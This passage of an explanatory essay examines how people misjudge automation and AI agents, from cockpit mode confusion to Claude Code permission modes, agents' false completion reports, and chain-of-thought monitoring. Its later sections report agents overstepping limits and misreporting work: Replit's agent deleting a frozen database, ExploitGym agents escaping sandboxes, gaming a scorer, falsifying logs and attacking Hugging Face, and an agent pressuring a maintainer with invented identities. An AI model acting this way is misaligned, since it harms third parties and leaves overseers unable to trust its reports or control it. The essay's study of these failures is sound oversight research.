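| Leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none, and 14 suggested at least one way that would not work |
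| Switch on a mode after entering new targets for it | 7 forgot at least once |

Disconnecting the automatic throttle matters because, below 64 knots, the system is still pushing the engines towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, the levers will move forward again. When asked directly about disconnecting the throttle, three of the 16 realised what they had missed, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand to be safe. Of the four who gave the right answer, one thought of disconnecting the throttle only as standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

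Three pilots could explain the automatic throttle correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods call this *inert knowledge*. It complicates the idea of a false process model, because a pilot may answer every question about a system correctly and still act on a mistaken belief about it.

In another probe, the simulator lost the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and the related symbols vanished from the pilot's display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

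Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees forgot to switch on a mode, nine times in total, while only two of the 14 experienced pilots did, once each. But the two groups differed little on most of the probes. Sarter and Woods explain convincingly why gaps in pilots' understanding persist. Poor feedback makes it hard to see what the automation is doing, and the situations that would expose a mistaken model of it seldom come up on ordinary flights, so pilots rarely find out that their model is wrong.

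These figures do not show how often pilots make such mistakes on a normal day, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult probes. The take-off result is also based on what pilots said they would do. A pilot who actually felt the levers pushing against their hand might work out the rest, although Sarter and Woods doubt it.

*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) describes a later experiment that tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic flight data much more than the mode indications. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic mode changes. At other times they saw the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A brighter display might help pilots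 notice the indications but would do little to help them understand what they mean.

### Strasbourg and San Francisco

On January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The aircraft had been descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast as the approach required.

On the A320, pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a speed, using the same knob and small display. A separate button selected which one. Sarter and Woods, writing about this kind of display in general, note that 2.5 degrees and 2,500 feet per minute look almost the same on it. At Strasbourg, 3.3 degrees would have been about right for the approach, so the obvious explanation is that the crew meant the number as an angle and the autopilot treated it as a speed.

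The French commission of inquiry concluded that it could not establish the reason for the fast descent with certainty. It thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or set the wrong number, and very unlikely that the control panel had failed. Rosenkrans quotes a passage from the accident report, by way of a research website, that attributes the descent to the crew's mistaken belief about the vertical mode. On its own, that passage makes the cause look more certain than the commission found it to be. Both pilots died, so nobody could ask them which mode they thought they were in, and the case for mode confusion rests largely on how well the numbers fit. The crew had also changed their landing plan late and were busy lining up with the runway, and the aircraft had no system to warn them that they were close to the ground.

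The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 survived its crash, so investigators could question them. On July 6, 2013, their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather and was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying, who was still training on the 777, selected the "flight level change" mode. But the altitude set on the panel was 3,000 feet, the height they would climb to if they abandoned the landing, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

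Moving the levers by hand in that mode put the automatic throttle into "hold", where it stays on but no longer controls speed. The pilot thought it would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. Speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, and the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended switching off of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to break off the landing. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation, inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, and fatigue. The false belief was therefore one of several causes, but it made the poor monitoring more likely, because a pilot who thinks the automation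 is controlling the speed has less reason to check it.

### Comparing the user's model with the machine's

Designers can look for such traps before anyone flies the aircraft. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann, 2002) describes a method that needs a model of the machine, a model of what the user thinks the machine does, and a list of the differences that matter for the task. Each model consists of states and the events that lead from one state to another.

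The analyst starts both models together and puts them through the same events. At each step they form a pair (u, m), where u is the state the user believes the machine is in and m is its actual state. Let g(u) be the behaviour the user expects and f(m) the behaviour the machine will show, both described only in as much detail as the task requires. The analyst follows every possible sequence of events and looks for pairs in which g(u) ≠ f(m), which Degani and Heymann call *error states*.

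It is important to follow all the sequences of events, because a mistaken belief may lead to a wrong prediction in only some of them. While Degani had his foot on the gas pedal, he already wrongly believed the cruise control was off, but he was right that the pedal controlled his speed. The car's behavior differed from what he expected only when he lifted his foot.

The comparison can reveal two further defects. In a *restricting state*, the user does not know that one of his actions can change the mode. In an *augmenting state*, he believes that a mode change is available when it is not.

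Claude Code, the agent Grigorev was using, makes a good test case because Anthropic publishes its rules. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews such actions instead. Users can also write "allow" rules that approve certain commands in advance. The rule `Bash(*)` approves nearly every shell command.

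A rule that broad would leave the classifier with almost nothing to review, so Claude Code suspends it when entering auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that such rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

In a hypothetical case, a developer grew tired of prompts last year, added `Bash(*)` to his settings and forgot about it. His sessions now start in auto mode. Today he has to change production infrastructure, and he wants to see each command before it runs, as Anthropic recommends for such high-stakes changes. He presses Shift+Tab, and the status bar shows manual mode is on.

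His model has two states. In auto mode the classifier reviews commands, and in manual mode Claude Code asks him. An accurate model of the machine needs at least three, because manual mode behaves differently depending on whether a broad rule is in force. The table compares the two models for terraform destroy, the command that destroyed Grigorev's site. The last two rows describe a separate session, in which he stays in auto mode.

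| Event | What the developer expects for the next terraform destroy | What Claude Code does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts in auto mode | The classifier reviews it | The classifier reviews it and by default blocks it |
| He switches to manual mode | Claude Code asks him | The command runs at once |
| In auto mode, the classifier blocks three actions in a row | Claude Code asks him | Claude Code asks him |
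| He approves the action it asks about | Claude Code goes on asking him | The classifier reviews it |

The dangerous mismatch is in the second row. The developer thinks he now makes the decisions that he used to leave to a program, but shell commands, which the program used to review, now get no review at all. He cannot tell this from the status bar, which shows manual mode whether or not the old rule exists, much as Degani's switches looked the same in two different states.

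The last row describes a restricting state that leads to a milder error. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Approving the prompted action also resumes auto mode, so a developer who thinks he is approving only that action is also letting the classifier decide on later ones.

The mode can change without the developer doing anything. If an administrator turns auto mode off for a whole organisation, sessions already running in auto mode leave it and show a message. According to Anthropic, leaving auto mode restores the rules that auto mode suspended. An administrator who turns it off for safety could therefore remove the only check on some developers' commands.

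One defence of the design is that the developer wrote the rule himself, Claude Code follows it, and anyone who remembered it would expect no prompt. But many users have broad rules they could forget. By June 2026, 5 percent of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A Python rule would allow a Python script that runs terraform destroy, though not the same command typed directly.

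The comparison shows that the error is possible, but not how common it is. Measuring that would require finding out what developers actually believe about manual mode. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that it remains hard to get an accurate mental model from a real operator, and describes one proposal to build such models from questionnaires and refine them step by step. Analysts often have to assume what a plausible user would believe instead.

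Some formal work avoids the difficulty by modelling only the machine. Rosenkrans describes a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins that used software to explore a simplified model of a regional jet's autopilot. Their partial analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored and missing feedback about the current mode. This kind of search can reveal that manual mode behaves in two ways, but predicting which behaviour will surprise the user requires a model of the user.

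### Hidden models, permissions and sub-agents

Other AI products have modes that their users cannot see or may misread. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switch to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. The switch failed for part of the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Users who judged GPT-5 by its answers that day might have underestimated it because they did not know which model had produced them.

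In Claude Code, the user also has to know which model is reviewing the agent's commands. If the usual classifier model is unavailable, Claude Code substitutes another. To find out which one reviewed a particular command, the user has to start the session with a debugging option and search the log.

Agents can delegate parts of a task to sub-agents. A developer can give a sub-agent its own permission mode, perhaps a stricter one, but Anthropic states that Claude Code ignores this setting while the main session is in auto mode. The sub-agent's actions then go through the same checks as the main agent's. A developer who does not know this may wrongly believe that the stricter mode is restricting the sub-agent.

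The name of a mode can mislead. In plan mode, Claude is supposed to research and propose changes without making them. In a terminal session where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions, Claude Code still instructs the model to plan without editing, but if the model tries to edit a file anyway, the edit goes through without a prompt. Plan mode also allows a mode error, because Shift+Tab normally leaves the mode but approves a finished plan if one is waiting for approval.

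In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents from two databases into 12 types of failure. An incident could belong to more than one type. None of the types is called mode confusion, but three are close to it.

In 88 incidents, people did not know that they were dealing with an AI, or in what role it was acting. For instance, when "Sam", an AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor, invented a company policy, customers took its reply for an official statement. In 38 incidents, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. In 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to his location and then named the nearest McDonald's, so he could not have learned its true permissions by asking it.

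The collection also includes cases where users believed they had changed a setting. In one, ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including people who had switched off its memory and personalisation.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on its configuration, not only on the underlying model. This is much the same lesson as in cockpits, where an aircraft can be safe in one mode and dangerous in another. But their counts cannot show how often users mistake the mode, because public databases contain only reported incidents, and the reports rarely record details such as approval settings consistently. The researchers also classified incidents by observable evidence and did not try to infer what people were thinking.

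### Where the cockpit analogy fails

The formal comparison works only if someone can write down the machine's model. According to the Boeing researchers whom Rosenkrans quotes, a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical flight. That is a lot for a pilot to remember, but engineers can list them all and the rules for entering and leaving each one. They can do the same for Claude Code's permission modes, of which there are only six.

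Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model, because its dispositions (the ways it tends to act in different circumstances) have no fixed number and no documented rules for moving between them. A small change in the wording of a request, or a sentence in a file the model reads, may alter what it does. No indicator shows the change, and the model's developers may not know about it either. An analyst can still test particular situations, but cannot follow every possible sequence of events.

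Auto mode combines the two kinds of system. Fixed rules determine which commands go to the classifier, but the classifier's verdict is a language model's judgement. The table above counts "the classifier reviews it" as one outcome, although the review may end in approval or in a block. A developer who knows he is in auto mode may therefore still be quite wrong about what will happen to his command.

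Instructions given in conversation are even less stable. If a user tells Claude not to push code to a shared repository, the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. But Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. If that happens, the user still believes pushes are prohibited when they no longer are, even though the permission mode has not changed. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a "deny" rule, which blocks the action in every mode.

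Wang and colleagues point out that the older research studied trained operators of automation with fixed functions, whereas ordinary users now give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. Pilots study each type of aircraft before they fly it, and many airlines require them to call out mode changes. If they still miss a third of the changes on their displays, people with no such training are unlikely to do better. Agent users also have to keep up with changes to the product. A developer who learned Claude Code's modes in July 2026 would have found a different default in August.

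Mode confusion is only one of the mistakes a developer can make about an agent. A developer may know which mode is active, which rules apply and which model is running, and still wrongly expect the agent to leave production data alone. This mistake is about the agent's capability or reliability, so a mode display could not correct it.

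## Not knowing what an AI agent is doing or has done

When a coding agent finishes a task, the developer usually reads a summary that the agent wrote. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The agents made an average of about 61 tool calls per session, and the summaries mentioned roughly one action in eleven. A reader with only the summary could recover about a fifth of the log.

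The summaries left things out and did not show where to look for the omissions. Summaries of sessions that later needed a human's correction were just as full as the others. The further an agent's work departed from the plan it had announced, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

People delegate work to save time, and checking a log of sixty tool calls uses up much of the time a developer saved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a task and come back to a report, which becomes their main account of what has changed. Agents that pick up the work in a new session also rely on such records.

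### Mistaken reports, flattering reports and missing records

A report can be *sincere but false*, meaning that it matches the agent's process model but that model is wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) gives an example from a simulated office, where an agent had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, the agent tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and Mike's chat stayed on the screen. The agent carried on as if it had switched chats and sent Mark's password to Mike. If it had then reported that Mark had his message, the report would have been sincere but false.

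An agent may also learn during training to write reassuring reports whatever happened, if graders reward work that looks successful. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims its o3 model made about its own actions.

Finally, an event can go *unrecorded*. In that case no report, log or alarm would reveal it, however carefully the overseer read them.

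These failures need different remedies. Pointing an agent to the evidence may correct a sincere mistake, but questioning an agent that has learned to reassure people may only produce more reassurance. If an event was not recorded, overseers need a new source of feedback. A false "done" looks the same whether the agent is sincerely mistaken or has learned to reassure people, and researchers mostly don't try to tell which it is. *MCAIR* (2026) treats a false report of completion as a mismatch with the record of the agent's actions, not as evidence of intentional deception, and Smyth and colleagues also avoid judging intent.

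### How often agents wrongly report success

For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, file storage and a command line. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. Some agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. These case studies show that agents using real tools sometimes misreport what they have done, but they cannot show how common this is.

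Yang and colleagues studied the reports that coding agents gave developers during ordinary work. They took 435 reports at random from a public collection of conversations and compared each with the records of the work before it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 percent. The count includes small errors as well as serious ones. In one case, an agent created four to-do files and then reported a total of 14 when there were ten.

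They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69 percent overstated success. The sample leaves out errors that users didn't notice, so the true mix may be different. The agents had often done real work and run real checks. One pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was accurate, but like the lamp at Three Mile Island, it didn't show what its reader wanted to know. It had tested the previous version, which was still running.

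Clearing up a false report was usually quick once somebody objected. The median case took three more messages from the user and less than six minutes of recorded agent time, so most of the danger comes from false reports that nobody questions.

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents admit to leaving work unfinished. They asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files in each scenario were together short enough for every model to take in at once, so the agents could have read everything. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file. They also planted defects in the files to see what incomplete reviews would miss.

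| What the agent did and reported | Runs (of 1,140) | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of runs, and 80 percent of those runs ended in a misleading report. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

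In this setting, an agent's claim to have opened all the files is weak evidence that it did. Even if every agent that opened them all had said so, the claim would have been true in only 366 of 775 cases, or 47 percent. Agents made the claim in 53 percent of incomplete runs, so even under that assumption, hearing it should reduce an overseer's odds that files remain unread by only about half.

The rates would probably be lower in easier work. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used only five scenarios. When they made agents share the work with sub-agents, more reviews were completed, but the agents were no more honest about the incomplete ones.

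Other tests measure failure against the final state of a simulated system. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used AppWorld, a set of tasks in imitation phone apps whose databases show whether the agent succeeded. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 76 percent of failures came with a claim of success. This is a share of failures rather than of all tasks, so it does not conflict with the 37 percent in real sessions. Feedback from outside the agent seems to make such false claims much less common. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) notes that Advani's rates were about ten times lower in the one domain where an independent simulator could verify the state.

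Agents also sometimes fail to report at all, which could cause a long delay for an overseer who waits for a report before acting. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* describes a program that stopped an agent's run if a required progress marker was missing or announced completion too early. Missing markers ended 23 percent of the runs, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6 percent.

False accounts can also pass from one agent to the next. After an agent condenses a long conversation, it continues from its own summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found summaries containing rules that nobody had given. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2 to 2.4 percent of the summaries and an invented authorisation in 0.1 to 1.3 percent. Invented authorisations are rarer but more worrying, because the agent may then do something that its user believes it has no permission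 to do.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts.

In a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin recalled that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, so he had been wrong to believe the data was lost. Grigorev made the opposite mistake, thinking he had backups when they were gone.

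It is unclear why the agent's account was wrong. Lemkin suspected that it had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. An agent that had learned to make its reports look good would be unlikely to exaggerate the damage, which suggests a sincere mistake. But an agent that had learned to please users might also agree with an upset user that things were as bad as he feared. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The agent's widely quoted explanation that it had "panicked" does not help, because it comes from the same agent whose earlier account was wrong.

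Lemkin could have got better information from Replit's quick-start guide, which explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. The Stack blamed him for not reading it. That is a little harsh, since the guide described rollback as affecting the development environment, and he had lost what he considered a production database. Trying the rollback would have been the surest check. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged this statement if he had known how unreliable such statements were.

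### Agents that OpenAI believed were isolated

A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI held a false belief about what its agents were doing. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI assumed that the agents could not reach the open internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both through a shared internal service that let them install software.

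METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

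OpenAI's technical report shows that its staff had seen signs of this for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident remained unaware of the board |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
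| July 5 | Signs that someone had taken control of the shared service | They secured the service and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | They stopped the tests and connected their agents to the break-in |

According to the July 17 entry, four days after the attack ended, OpenAI was still asking about it in the mistaken belief that the company might be a victim.

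So the evidence that would have corrected the belief existed, but either it did not reach the people making the decisions or they did not understand it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Evaluators could also have tested the isolation directly by writing a harmless file from one sandbox and checking whether an agent in another could read it. METR's team did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so that part relies on the company's own account.

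Some of the agents' actions may have left no trace. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of what they did, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, where the command shown was not the one the system had run. The cases METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. Some agents also tried to trigger resets that would have wiped their recent history. METR doubts that they succeeded before July 13, but notes that its investigators might not have seen a successful attempt.

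OpenAI's technical report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that the transcripts it received contained altered output, unless the graders and monitors read a different record. Until someone explains the discrepancy, an overseer should not assume that a log is accurate merely because the agent did not write it.

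The agents also had a false belief about their overseers. They thought that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their effort into deceiving this check, but OpenAI had never switched it on.

### The code that a maintainer refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem on July 28, 2026. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff did not expect the agents to use that access against real people. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

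In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

The maintainer did not work for AISI and had no part in supervising the test. AISI's own staff learned of the activity only after general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

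AISI also cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent may have thought that some of the people it targeted were part of the exercise.

### Written reasoning as feedback

METR could investigate the agents' motives because many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the *chain of thought*, gives an overseer another feedback channel. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

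*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had evidently used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

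An overseer is therefore mistaken to treat clean reasoning as proof of clean behaviour. But reasoning that reveals a problem only some of the time can still be useful. Suppose a model mentions a forbidden shortcut in 25 percent of the cases where it takes one, and appears to mention one in 0.5 percent of the cases where it does not. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 50, far above the threshold of 2 in the earlier example, so the overseer should block the action. If the model mentions no shortcut, the ratio is about 0.75, which should barely change her mind.

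The chance of catching something also grows with the number of agents doing it. If ten agents take the shortcut and each independently has a 25 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance that none does is about 6 percent. Planning an attack over several days without writing anything down is also much harder for a model than silently following a hint.

The July incident supports this reply. The agents often discussed cheating and tampering openly in their reasoning. OpenAI already had monitors, which are programs that read models' reasoning and flag trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used hindsight during its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse on a problem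 that nobody has seen before.

Even faithful reasoning can mislead an overseer, because it contains the agent's own mistakes. The agent that sent Mark's password to Mike acted as if it had opened the right chat, and a monitor that read only its reasoning might have believed that it had. Advani found a related weakness in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model with a false-success rate of 79 percent on one set of tasks. In its reasoning, the model tended to justify the conclusion that the task was complete instead of checking it.

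It is uncertain how long agents' reasoning will remain informative to overseers. The agents in the OpenAI incident worked hard to falsify records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. One of them wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR is unsure why, but suggests that they may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, a developer that rewarded models for innocent-looking reasoning could teach them to hide the evidence overseers now rely on.

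## Misjudging what an AI system can do

Even a complete and accurate log shows only what an agent has done so far. An overseer deciding what to let the agent do next has to infer what it can do, usually from a few successes and failures.

People routinely infer one ability from another when they judge each other. Someone who hears a new colleague explain a difficult point of tax law will assume that she can also add up a column of figures, and will almost certainly be right, because people who learn the first have nearly always learned the second. Language models acquire their abilities differently, so a model can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people.

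### Generalising from a single answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these inferences in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

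For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict fairly well. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time after a right one. For example, people become only slightly more confident in an AI system's chemistry when it names a colour correctly, but they lose some confidence when it gets the colour wrong.

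These would be sensible rules for judging a person, but they often failed for Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta. It calculated an economic quantity correctly, which made participants more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but then it got the arithmetic wrong. It worked out which position one football player ended up in after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle about her teammate.

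Because of such gaps, a better model can give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model does at least as well on any test. But a user who sees the first model fail at both kinds of calculus will give it only arithmetic, and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem may trust it with all her mathematics. If her questions are split equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

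To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched eight models' performance. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let b be the person's belief, as a probability, that it will be correct. The score for that question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. Someone with these priorities should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). This is the approval rule from the first section, with α in place of L/B, so the earlier example of L = 99 and B = 1 means using the model only when b is at least 99 percent.

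When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best average score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 99 percent threshold, it had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to use the models where they should not.

GPT-4's last place is less alarming than it sounds. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and both results mean people gave those answers a little over a 60 percent chance of being right. A model also doesn't score better for making fewer mistakes, so an overseer who trusted GPT-4 too readily might still have ended up with fewer wrong answers than one who used Alpaca. And the beliefs in this comparison were BERT's predictions of what people would think. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's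 mistakes were no easier to foresee than those of a much weaker model.

The models and people's experience of them have changed a lot since 2024. Vafa and colleagues expected this and recommended repeating the survey over time.

### Why longer explanations mislead

An overseer can often read both the answer she is judging and the system's explanation of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps.

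When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Steyvers and colleagues call the probability of the chosen answer the model's confidence, which users normally don't see. In their experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most of them knew too little about the topics to check the answers themselves.

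The researchers took pairs of one correct and one wrong answer and calculated how often the correct one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' own confidence was higher for the correct answer in 75 to 78 percent of pairs, while the confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations was higher in 59 or 60 percent. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that is a d' of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the people. The models' confidence could have helped warn users of wrong answers, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

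On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure of, and the models got only about half right. Participants who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. But that would not explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

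In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted an explanation less when it began with "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who feels reassured by an agent's three careful paragraphs about a code change may be making the same mistake.

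The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants were better at recognising doubtful answers in these cases, but their own answers were no more accurate, because recognising a doubtful answer did not give them the right one. An overseer who can pass doubtful cases to an expert would probably benefit more.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how readers can mistake a language model's polish for knowledge, because models imitate the way experts write, with citations, orderly structure and a confident tone. A model that will discuss any subject can also seem competent in all of them. A narrower system, such as a chess program, doesn't give that impression.

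### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that people may not correct such beliefs even after they have used a system for a while. The researchers, from METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

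The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Even after doing the work themselves, they were wrong by about 40 percentage points, in the direction they had expected.

A developer who overestimates how much time an agent saves may give it too much work and leave too little time to check that work.

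The slowdown made headlines, but METR (2025) was more confident in its finding that people estimated poorly. The slowdown result is now out of date, because METR (2026) got different results in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first study, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
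| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than the later figures suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement.

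Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the first one, because they rely on what people believe. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two figures can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive data dashboard that adds little.

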